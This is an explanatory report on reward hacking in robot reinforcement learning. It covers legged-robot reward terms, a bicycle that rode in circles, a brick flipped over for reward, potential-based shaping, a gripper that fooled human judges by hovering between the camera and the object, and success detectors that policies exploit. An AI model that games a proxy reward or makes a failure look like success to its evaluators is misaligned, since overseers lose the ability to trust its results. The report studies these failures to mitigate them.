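# Reward hacking in robots: how flawed reward functions in continuous control lead to unsafe behaviour

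## How a reward trains a robot, and what it can leave out

Reinforcement learning trains a robot to do something without anyone programming its movements. An engineer writes a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, and a computer searches by trial and error for behaviour with a high score. The score is called the reward. Four-legged robots learn to climb stairs this way, and robot arms learn to stack blocks. But the formula rarely matches exactly what the engineer had in mind, so the search can find behaviour that scores well and fails at the real task. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which a boat in the video game CoastRunners circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. This report covers the same problem in robots.

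### The control loop

A learning robot repeatedly reads its sensors and sends commands to its motors, while software computes the reward for each instant. The *policy* is the function that turns sensor readings into commands. It is usually a neural network, and its output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, points out that in Go or an Atari game the policy picks from a finite set of moves, while a robot's action is a list of real numbers, such as joint angles or torques. Choosing such numbers many times a second is called *continuous control*.

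Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy of this kind for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot has to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles at the speed an operator sets. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the body's velocity and tilt, the position and speed of every joint, its own previous output and 108 measurements of the ground nearby. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a simpler controller turns the targets into torque.

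One reward covers one instant, and a robot can do well for an instant by lunging forward and then falling on its face. So training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a fixed number of steps, one can also sum the rewards without γ. A mathematical reason for discounting, according to OpenAI, is that an infinite sum of rewards may not converge to a finite value, but a discounted sum does under reasonable conditions.

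The discount also weakens penalties for delayed damage, which matters for safety. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trains a simulated humanoid with γ = 0.99, also at 50 steps a second. At that setting, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of its original value (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. If a harsh gait ruined a gearbox after an hour, even a penalty for that failure would have almost no effect on the return of the steps that caused it.

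At the start of training, the robot mostly falls over. The network outputs an average command and the software adds random noise to it, so some attempts go better than others by luck. The learning algorithm compares the result of each action with how well the policy usually does from the same position. It then adjusts the parameters to make actions that did better than usual more likely and the others less likely, and repeats the process with new attempts from the slightly changed policy. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, updated the policy after every 24 steps and stopped after 1,500 updates, which took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor. A single robot would have to walk nonstop for about 34 days to gather as much experience, which is a major reason so much of this training happens in simulation.

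The engineer's purpose can affect training only through the reward formula and, less directly, through the choice of terrain and tasks the robot practises on.

### What a walking reward looks like

No sensor reports whether a robot is walking well. Engineers therefore list quantities that a computer can measure and that have something to do with walking well, give each a weight, and add them up:

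r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The reward that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal has nine terms. (They also multiply every weight by the length of a time step, which leaves the proportions alone.)

| Term | What the formula measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | 1 when forward and sideways speed match the command, falling towards 0 as the error grows | +1 |
| Turning speed | the same, for turning | +0.5 |
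| Bouncing | square of the body's vertical speed | −4 |
| Rolling and pitching | square of the body's speed of rotation about the horizontal axes | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | squares of joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 |
| Torque | square of the joint torques | −0.00002 |
| Jerky commands | square of the rate at which joint targets change | −0.25 |
| Collisions | number of contacts by knees or shanks, or by feet against a vertical surface | −0.001 |
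| Long steps | for each foot, seconds in the air minus half a second | +2 |

The first two rows describe the task itself. The penalties on torque, joint motion, jerky commands and collisions are meant to make the movement smoother and more natural, and the researchers say the reward for long steps makes the gait look better. *SayTap* (2023), a system that turns language into gaits for four-legged robots, labels each of its eight reward terms by purpose. Three describe the task, three help the policy keep working when it moves from simulation to the real robot, and two keep the motion natural. Adding extra reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*.

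The pattern has changed little since 2021. The reward in *CARO* (2026), a recent method for four-legged robots, has fourteen terms, including most of the nine above. Humanoid rewards often have twenty or more, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which argues for a much shorter list, partly because fewer terms are easier to tune. Each added term can rule out some bad behaviour, but it also adds a weight that somebody has to get right.

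Engineers find these weights largely by trying values and watching the robot, and the results vary widely. For example, two published reward formulas train four-legged robots to walk at a commanded speed. The penalty for a collision is a thousandth of the reward for perfect speed tracking in Rudin and colleagues' formula, but equal to it in *CARO*'s.

The shape of a term matters as well as its weight. The speed term for ANYmal is exp(−error²/0.25), which is flat near zero error, so a robot that should stand still but drifts at 0.2 metres a second still receives 85% of the full amount. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a library of simulated training tasks that covers many legged robots, uses the same weighted sum and then clips the total so that it never falls below zero. At any moment when the penalties already outweigh the positive terms, another violation does not reduce the reward.

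### Proxy reward and true objective

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the computable formula that training maximises in its place. A *reward misspecification* is a difference between the proxy reward and the true objective, which can remain in the code for years without causing trouble. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that exploits this difference to gain proxy reward while failing to meet the true objective or working against it.

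In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase to mean much the same as reward hacking. They blame the description of the task, because the learning algorithm did what it was built to do. Someone who only wants better algorithms could take the result as a good sign. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. They distinguish flawed rewards from cases in which the learner breaks the limits of its training environment, which for robots is often a simulator with imperfect physics.

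Designers use proxies because real tasks involve many conflicting aims, and a proxy is easier to measure or optimise. Dharna and colleagues add that the true objective may be too rare an event to learn from. A robot that keeps falling over at the start of training will never deliver a parcel across town by luck, so a reward for delivered parcels alone would give the algorithm nothing to compare.

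*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the differences into three types. The paper illustrates them with road traffic, but each type has a counterpart in robotics.

*Misweighting* means that the proxy and the true objective include the same considerations but weight them differently. Rudin and colleagues found that their simulated robots always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held their bodies unreasonably high or low. Tuning the reward weights fixed these problems. The dragging leg fits the definition well, but the body height fits less well because none of the nine reward terms covers height (*CARO* has one that does), even though reweighting them was enough to correct it.

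In an *ontological* misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the intended concept. Pan and colleagues give the example of congestion, which a city could define by long commutes or by low average speed, though the two don't always occur together. Krakovna and colleagues recount a task in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block over instead of stacking it.

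In a *scope* misspecification, the reward measures the right thing over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion into side streets. For a robot, the domain can be a set of joints. The waist of Bora's simulated humanoid ended up at the limit of its range after the reward stopped covering it.

The types overlap. For example, one proxy that Pan and colleagues built for a simulated epidemic leaves out political cost altogether. They classify it as ontological, but one could equally describe it as giving political cost a weight of zero.

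### Goodhart's law and a worked example

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned scattered observations of this sort into a research agenda. They listed five practical problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, objectives that are impractical to check often, dangerous experiments during learning, and conditions that differ from those in training. Their example throughout is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which can disable its vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make new messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up.

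Careful engineering can fix some flawed rewards, but Amodei and colleagues argue that these flaws share causes that care alone does not remove. A robot sees only part of the room, so its reward has to rest on partial evidence, and a complicated system offers more loopholes than a simple one. Retuning did fix ANYmal's dragging leg, but that fix depended on somebody noticing the problem, which was easy to see on a screen.

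Another of the causes they list is Goodhart's law, from economics, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In an ordinary office, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses goes up with the amount of cleaning it does. That correlation can fail once the robot is rewarded for using bleach, because it can then earn reward by pouring the bottle down the drain.

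For example, a delivery robot might control only its speed, v. The engineer rewards speed and subtracts a penalty for energy use, so the proxy reward is v − 0.1v². Driving fast also damages the robot and the things it bumps into, but the engineer has left out the penalty for that damage, 0.15v². The true objective is therefore v − 0.1v² − 0.15v², or v − 0.25v².

| Speed v | Proxy reward | True objective |
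|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |

The proxy reward is highest at v = 5, where its slope, 1 − 0.2v, is zero. Training pushes the robot toward that speed, where the proxy reward is 2.5 but the true value is −1.25. This is worse than leaving the robot switched off, which has a true value of 0. The slope of the true objective is 1 − 0.5v, so the best speed is 2, with a true value of 1.

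The proxy reward and the real results improve together up to v = 2, so an engineer who tested slow early policies would reasonably conclude that the proxy was sound. If the robot's motors could not exceed v = 2, the fault would never show. The reward would still be misspecified, but there would be no reward hacking. From v = 2 to v = 5, the real results get worse as the proxy reward rises. Existing theory on when a proxy can fail in this way is relevant to why more capable controllers sometimes do worse.

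Even a rough damage term seems much better than none. If the engineer adds one at half the correct size, 0.075v², the proxy peaks at a speed of about 2.9, where the true value is about 0.82 out of a possible 1. This result is specific to these curves, but it helps explain why reward functions for walking end up with so many terms.

### Failures that look like reward hacking

Many robots fail even when their reward is adequate, and on video these failures can look like reward hacking. The most useful thing to check is the proxy reward, which in reward hacking is high while the robot does the wrong thing.

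When a robot performs badly because its learning is incomplete, its proxy reward is also low. Rudin and colleagues found that their algorithm struggled when each simulated robot contributed less than about half a second of continuous experience per update. The resulting policy may stumble in ways that look perverse, but stumbling earns it no extra reward, and better training helps. If the policy is instead exploiting a flawed reward, the same improvements in training tend to entrench the behaviour.

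A policy that does well in training by any standard can also fail in a situation unlike those it trained on. Bora trained a simulated humanoid with its arms fixed in place. When one arm was out to the side, the robot tipped over within about two seconds, though nothing in the reward encouraged falling. The steady sideways load fell on a hip joint that was already the most heavily loaded. The real ANYmal had a similar but milder problem. It builds a height map of the ground from laser scans, and because this map is much worse than the one in simulation, the policy became less robust. Rudin and colleagues therefore capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres a second.

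Hardware can also break, so that the policy sends a sensible command and the joint does something else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists faults in the action path and bugs in the simulator separately from reward hacking in its table of diagnoses. For faults in the action path, it advises checking what the machine actually executed. It also advises engineers to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward. Without such a log, the high reward of a hacked run looks like success.

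These categories can overlap. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated experiment modelled on real failures of the motion sensors in legged robots. Whenever contact forces and forward speed both passed a threshold, the faulty sensor added a bonus of ten times the contact force to the reward. A standard learning algorithm trained on this corrupted reward did worse at the original task than one that never received the bonus. The sensor fault came first, and training then adapted the policy to it. If the sensor had failed only after the robot was in service and no longer learning, it would have been an ordinary breakdown.

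### What a physical machine adds

A real robot can push too hard on things, so its reward has to penalise excessive force. The humanoid reward in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises landings in which the force on a foot exceeds 1,100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 110-kilogram load, and feet that move up or down faster than 1.5 metres a second close to the ground. Below those thresholds, both penalties are zero. ANYmal's nine reward terms include joint torque and a count of collisions, but none measures how hard a collision is.

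Robots also wear out, which limits how much they can be tested. *Around the World* (2026), a study of a 270-gram four-legged robot, ran few trials to limit wear on the mechanism, with five runs per orientation for speed tracking and six per condition for recovery. A test of that size will usually miss a fault that appears once in a hundred runs. Simulation allows a hundred runs or more, but it includes only the wear that the simulator models.

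People near the robot are the most obvious omission. ANYmal's reward treats a knee hitting a stair and a knee hitting a person's leg as the same event, with the same weight of 0.001. This is unremarkable in a research project whose simulation contains no people, but it would be a serious gap in a warehouse. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because its reward puts no value on keeping the vase upright. Adding a penalty for the vase is easy, but a room contains many other things the robot could damage.

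In simulation, a robot that falls is reset to its starting position, and the fall wastes only a fraction of a second of computing. A real fall can break the robot or whatever it lands on. Trial and error is therefore hazardous when a robot learns on real hardware. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Training in simulation avoids that risk, but the finished policy still has to run on hardware. When Rudin and colleagues moved their policy to the real ANYmal, they sent its output directly to the motors as joint targets, without extra filtering or limit checks.

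## The bicycle that rode in circles and the block that was turned over

Reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress, led to two of the best-known failures in robot learning, one with a simulated bicycle and one with a simulated arm. In both cases, the designers rewarded something that normally happens on the way to success, and the system learned to collect that reward without succeeding.

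### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a simulated bicycle to learn to balance and steer to a goal at the same time. Their algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates how much reward each action will lead to and corrects the estimates as the bicycle rides. In their first experiments, they rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and the researchers recognised that their reward function favoured this.

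Suppose, for illustration, that the bicycle earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and rides in circles, with each lap 100 metres long. The circle is 100/π ≈ 31.8 metres across, so the bicycle gets 31.8 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap and earns 31.8 points. It loses no points when it moves away again during the other half. It therefore earns another 31.8 points every lap for as long as it keeps riding.

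A direct ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and then ends. Circling overtakes that total on the 32nd lap. If the designer adds a 10,000-point bonus for arriving, circling overtakes the new total on the 346th lap.

A time penalty helps only if it is large enough. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a toy example in which every move loses one point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns an extra three. A move forward and a move back then earn a net point, so going back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. In the circle example, the bicycle earns about 0.32 points per metre ridden, so a smaller penalty per metre would still leave circling with a net reward. A long, narrow loop pointing at the goal would earn nearly 0.5 points per metre.

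With discounting, circling does not always earn more than riding straight to the goal. If the bicycle covers one metre per step and γ is 0.999, circling forever is worth about 318 points. A direct ride is worth only about 95 points if the goal is 100 metres away, but about 632 if it is 1,000 metres away. A bicycle might still circle in the second case because it has not learned to ride straight. Cook's *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* mentions an earlier reinforcement-learning approach that still could not hold a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. Poor steering may therefore have contributed to the circles in 1998, alongside the flawed reward.

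Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get their bicycle to balance and reach the goal in simulation. They also proposed a hierarchy of reward signals to keep the extra reward separate from the reward for the basic task. Work on physical bicycles came much later. In *CycleRL*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present their system as the first deep reinforcement learning framework for carrying robust bicycle control from simulation to reality.

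The same loop can appear wherever a learner can undo its progress without penalty and then repeat it. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in the video game StarCraft II, where the designers rewarded a team of learning agents for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that grew back. The agents stopped killing these enemies and let their shields recover so they could damage them again.

### The block

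The second case is a task with several stages. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. The arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the researchers rewarded only a finished stack and started each run with both bricks on the table, the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces a stack.

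They therefore designed a reward that rises as the arm gets through the task:

| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the brick | the fingers get closer to the first brick | rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Reaching | the point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping | the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying | the arm holds the brick and brings it closer to its place on the second | rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
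| Stacking | the bricks are stacked | 1 |

The arm receives these rewards at every step, so it keeps collecting them while the brick stays in the air. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching helped it learn to grasp faster, but it learned to stack only with the full set of reward terms.

Earlier drafts of the reward failed in odd ways. In one, the software calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, which led to the overturned block mentioned earlier. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face. The grasping term relies on the assumption that a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. That is reasonable for the brick as a whole, but an arm can raise the bottom face by tipping the brick upside down.

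The two accounts differ slightly. Popov and colleagues call the faulty term a grasping reward and describe the episode in part of one sentence. Krakovna and colleagues, writing three years later, say the arm earned the reward for the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Both describe the same behaviour and attribute it to a badly chosen measuring point.

Unlike the bicycle, which had to keep undoing its progress to earn more reward, the arm could turn the brick over once and collect reward for the rest of the run.

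Popov and colleagues report two other failures. Sometimes the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. At other times it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the weights in the table, stacking is still the better policy, because a finished stack earns 1 per step and holding the brick in the ideal place earns at most 0.5. If letting go means ten steps without reward, the arm loses at most five points and makes them up within ten steps of stacking. But a learner that improves by small changes may never get past those steps, and the reward then guides it poorly even though the policy that earns the most reward is the right one.

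The final reward, with its 3 cm grasping term, did produce stacking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description of the goal would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that are both obvious once someone has seen the failure.

Popov and colleagues also trained an arm without shaping rewards. They started practice runs at random points along successful attempts by an arm they had already trained, so the new learner often began close to a finished stack. With a reward for the finished stack alone, every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. This method removes the loopholes in the intermediate rewards, but it requires a person or an existing policy that can already do the task. Across 1,000 random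 starts, the trained policies for the full task succeeded 95.5% of the time. In early experiments on a physical arm, the researchers generally found learning speed and performance similar to those in simulation, but the brick-flipping comes from the simulated study.

### A shaping reward that cannot pay for loops

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add a shaping reward without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state of the robot and its surroundings a number, called its *potential* and written Φ (phi). A higher potential usually means that the robot is closer to success. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

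F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, this is the change in potential. The robot gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses the same amount when it moves back.

Over a whole run the extra rewards nearly all cancel. Call the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and discount each extra reward in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps only the two ends are left:

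total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If γ = 1 and the robot returns to where it started, s_N and s₀ are the same state and the total is zero. The robot therefore gains nothing from following any closed loop, even repeatedly.

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. The total extra reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. This shifts the return of every policy that starts there by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

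The same argument works from any point in a run. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. With shaping, it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount does not depend on the action, so the best action in that state stays the same. As Klassen notes, the equation holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) shows that the guarantee also covers policies that choose actions partly at random.

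The natural potential for the bicycle is minus its distance from the goal in metres. With γ = 1, the bicycle gains one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses one for each metre it moves away. Over the 100-metre lap, it gains 31.8 points while approaching and loses 31.8 while retreating. A smaller penalty for retreat would still reward circling. At half a point per metre, the bicycle would gain 15.9 points per lap.

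When γ is below 1, the bicycle can earn shaping rewards by standing still, but this gives it no advantage over riding to the goal. If γ = 0.99 and the bicycle stands still 1,000 metres from the goal, it receives −990 + 1,000 = 10 points per step. Ten points a step forever, discounted at 0.99, add up to 1,000, which is also the total shaping reward for riding straight to the goal. The base reward for arriving therefore still decides which policy is best.

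Shaping that doesn't change the ranking can still speed up learning by giving the learner a better first guess. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves for several algorithms that learn Q-values that a learner receiving the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates. The ideal potential of a state is the best return available from it, which in practice the designer has to estimate.

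Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where each step lost the learner one point and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a harder version, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential also counted the flags already collected. These potentials substantially reduced learning time. The flags resemble the stages of the brick task, so one could build a potential for reaching, grasping and stacking in the same way.

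Other forms of shaping lack this general guarantee. Ng and colleagues prove that any other change, except rescaling the whole reward and adding a constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Other changes can be harmless for a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies.

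### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem compares the shaped reward with the base reward and takes the base reward as given, so whether it would have helped with the brick depends on the purpose of the height measurement. Suppose the base reward is 1 for a finished stack, and the height of the brick's bottom face only guides learning. If the height is used as a potential, the arm earns something once, when it turns the brick over, and this cannot change which policy is best. The mistake might slow learning, but an upside-down brick could not outrank a stack. If the height of the bottom face is itself the base reward, turning the brick over is a good policy under that reward, and potential-based shaping will preserve the error.

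The extra reward can also cause problems when a run ends. Suppose γ = 1 and the bicycle falls over after riding 300 metres towards a goal 1,000 metres away. If the software gives the fallen bicycle the potential of the place where it fell, −700, the total extra reward is 300. A fall at the start would earn nothing, and a fall just short of the goal would earn almost 1,000. Because the extra reward depends on where the run ends, a reckless policy that crashes near the goal can score higher than a careful one that covers less ground.

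The usual remedy is to give every final state a potential of zero. Every run that ends then receives 1,000 points of shaping in total. The run that falls at 300 metres receives 300 points in its earlier steps and the other 700 in its last step. The 700 points are correct, although they would look like a bug in a log of the rewards, and removing them would break the guarantee.

The theorem also doesn't cover how close training gets to the best policy. The arm that kept holding its brick shows why this matters, because the learner got stuck even though its reward already favoured stacking.

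### Shaping in current robot rewards

No one seems to have published a count of how many robot rewards from 2025 and 2026 use potential-based shaping. The walking rewards of those years suggest that it is not the standard approach. *CARO* and *MuJoCo Playground*, for instance, rely largely on terms that score each instant rather than on differences in potential.

For many of these terms there is a good reason. An engineer who penalises torque wants a gentler gait to become the best policy, but potential-based shaping is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. If the torque penalty were rewritten as a change in potential, it would cancel out over the run, and a violent gait would be penalised no more than a smooth one. Torque also depends on the robot's action, while the potential in the theorem depends only on the state.

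A walking reward therefore often has no separate base reward to protect. The speed terms and penalties together are the designer's attempt to describe good walking, and the theorem cannot show whether that description is right. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues write that designing and tuning the reward is often the main challenge in building these systems, and warn that naive rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour and make performance erratic.

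Potential-based shaping is more useful for terms that only mark progress, such as distance to a doorway or to an object the robot should pick up. Similar terms appear in driving rewards. Some engineers probably use it without calling it that, because a term that rewards approach and penalizes retreat at the same rate is potential-based when γ = 1, and approximately so with discounting.

Other parts of the code, such as the clipping at zero in *MuJoCo Playground*, can undo the protection. If an engineer clipped the bicycle's potential-based reward in the same way, with no other terms in the sum, each metre of approach would still earn a point and each metre of retreat would earn zero. This is the reward from the first 1998 experiments, so a lap of 100 metres would again earn 31.8 points.

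## The gripper that only seemed to hold the object

Engineers wrote the rewards for the bicycle and the brick-stacking arm as formulas. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good formula, yet almost anyone can watch a video and say whether the robot did well. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on such judgements. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, and the people judging the videos mistook this for a grasp.

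The account comes from OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which covers the episode in two sentences and a short animation. The post shows that the behaviour occurred in simulation, but gives no figures for how often it occurred or how many judgements were used in training.

### Turning choices into a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explain the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People find it hard to score videos consistently, so the researchers show a person two clips, each one or two seconds long, and ask which is better. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score every instant so that the preferred clips get higher totals. The policy trains on these scores, and its new behaviour supplies clips for further comparisons.

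Let R_A and R_B be the total predicted rewards of clips A and B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If the totals are equal, the predicted chance that the person picks A is one half. If A has a total of 3 and B has a total of 1, it is about 88%. The penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to that choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B. Training reduces the sum of these penalties, so the choices that the predictor got badly wrong tend to change the predictor most. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two ratings to predict who will win.

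People sometimes click the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that an answer is random. They also average several predictors and ask people mostly about pairs of clips on which the predictors disagree.

The method needs little human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the tasks' own reward formulas. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI says that a reward formula written by hand in two hours produced a less elegant flip. The results with real human feedback come from a single training run per task, so they give little idea of how much the outcome varies.

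A reward learned from videos can cover only what the videos show. The usual reward formulas for these simulated tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because a viewer cannot see torque. That suited an experiment on human judgement, but on a physical robot it would remove a protection for the motors and gearboxes, and a gait could look graceful while overloading a joint.

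### What one camera hides

Dharna and colleagues attribute the gripper's behaviour to people watching it from a single viewpoint. A camera records the direction of each thing in front of it but not the distance. If the object is one metre from the camera and the gripper is 10 centimetres closer on the same line of sight, the two overlap in the image. The gripper looks about 11% larger than it would at the object (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), but a viewer would have to know its exact size to notice that in a two-second clip.

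The reward predictor could not correct this because it learns what people prefer, and they preferred a gripper that seemed to hold the object to one that plainly missed it. It could therefore predict every choice perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would only make its predictions more confident. Allowing for random answers doesn't help either, because viewers who see the same misleading picture tend to make the same mistake.

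Hovering is probably also easier to learn. The gripper only has to move between the camera and the object, while a real grasp requires the fingers to close around the object and keep hold of it. A learner that starts with random movements is likely to hover in the right place long before it manages a grasp.

Some early movements happened to look like grasping, people preferred those clips, and the algorithm made the movements more common. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators. The viewers were certainly fooled, but this training process requires no intention to deceive.

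The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The post doesn't report success rates before and after the change. A second camera at the side would presumably have helped too, since it would show the 10-centimetre gap directly. With either remedy, someone first has to notice that the grasp is fake.

Continued human feedback solves a different problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes avoided losing points but never scored, which led to very long rallies. If people keep comparing new clips as the policy changes, they can mark down a strange behaviour soon after it appears, provided they can see what is wrong with it.

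### A classifier as the judge

A person can't watch every attempt a robot arm makes over several hours, so engineers often train a *success detector*, a model that estimates from an image the probability p that the robot has done the task. *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, describes a common choice of reward, the logarithm of p. The reward is about −0.01 when p is 0.99, −0.69 when p is 0.5, and −4.6 when p is 0.01.

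A policy can therefore find images that the detector misjudges. A detector learns from a limited set of examples, and its output is largely unreliable for images very different from those. Random movement rarely produces an image with a wrongly high score, but once the robot has come across one, training reinforces the movements that led to it, so such images become more common.

For example, suppose a simpler detector checks whether a robot has put a mug on a coaster. It gives a reward of 1 for an image it classifies as a success and 0 for any other. It classifies 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 98%. Ten of its 200 mistakes are on images of the same pose, in which the mug is behind the coaster but looks as if it is on it from the camera's position.

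A policy that always leaves the mug in that pose never succeeds, but it earns a reward of 1 on every run. A second policy puts the mug on the coaster in 90% of its runs. If the detector correctly classifies 98% of this policy's successes and 98% of its failures, the policy earns an average of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884, so training favours the first policy.

If the engineer corrects the other 190 mistakes, the accuracy rises to 99.9%, but the first policy still earns 1 on every run. The misjudged pose makes up one test image in 1,000 but all of that policy's final images, so the error rate rises from 0.1% on the test set to 100% in use. A low error rate on the test set guarantees a low error rate in use only if the policy produces images similar to those in the test set, and training changes which images it produces.

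*CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards in robot training, cites a paper subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is the difference in return between the best possible policy and the one the robot learned.

### Returning the policy's own images as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a remedy called VICE. The user supplies only examples of success. The robot tries the task, and the software adds images of the attempt to the classifier's training data, labelled as failures. The classifier learns to tell the user's examples from the robot's attempts, the policy trains on the updated classifier, and the process repeats. If the policy keeps returning to a pose that the classifier misjudges, images of that pose accumulate among the failures and the pose's score falls.

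The obvious objection is that the robot will eventually succeed, and the software will label those images as failures too. In a simple version of the method, one can work out what happens. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of success examples and images from the policy. The best possible output for a given image is then

p = s / (s + f)

where s is how common the image is among the success examples and f is how common it is among the policy's images. The misjudged mug pose never occurs among the success examples, so s is 0 and the output falls towards 0. A genuine success occurs in both groups. When it is equally common in both, the output is 0.5, which gives a reward of −0.69. If the fake success has fallen to 0.01, its reward is −4.6. The policy therefore still earns more by doing the task.

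Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks and measured how far from the goal each run ended. A point had to reach a target in a maze, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away, and an arm with seven joints had to push a cylinder to a target. The ordinary classifier learned from the same kind of success examples as VICE, but its failure examples came from a policy that moved at random. A third policy received the true reward whenever it was in the goal region.

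| Task | Ordinary classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

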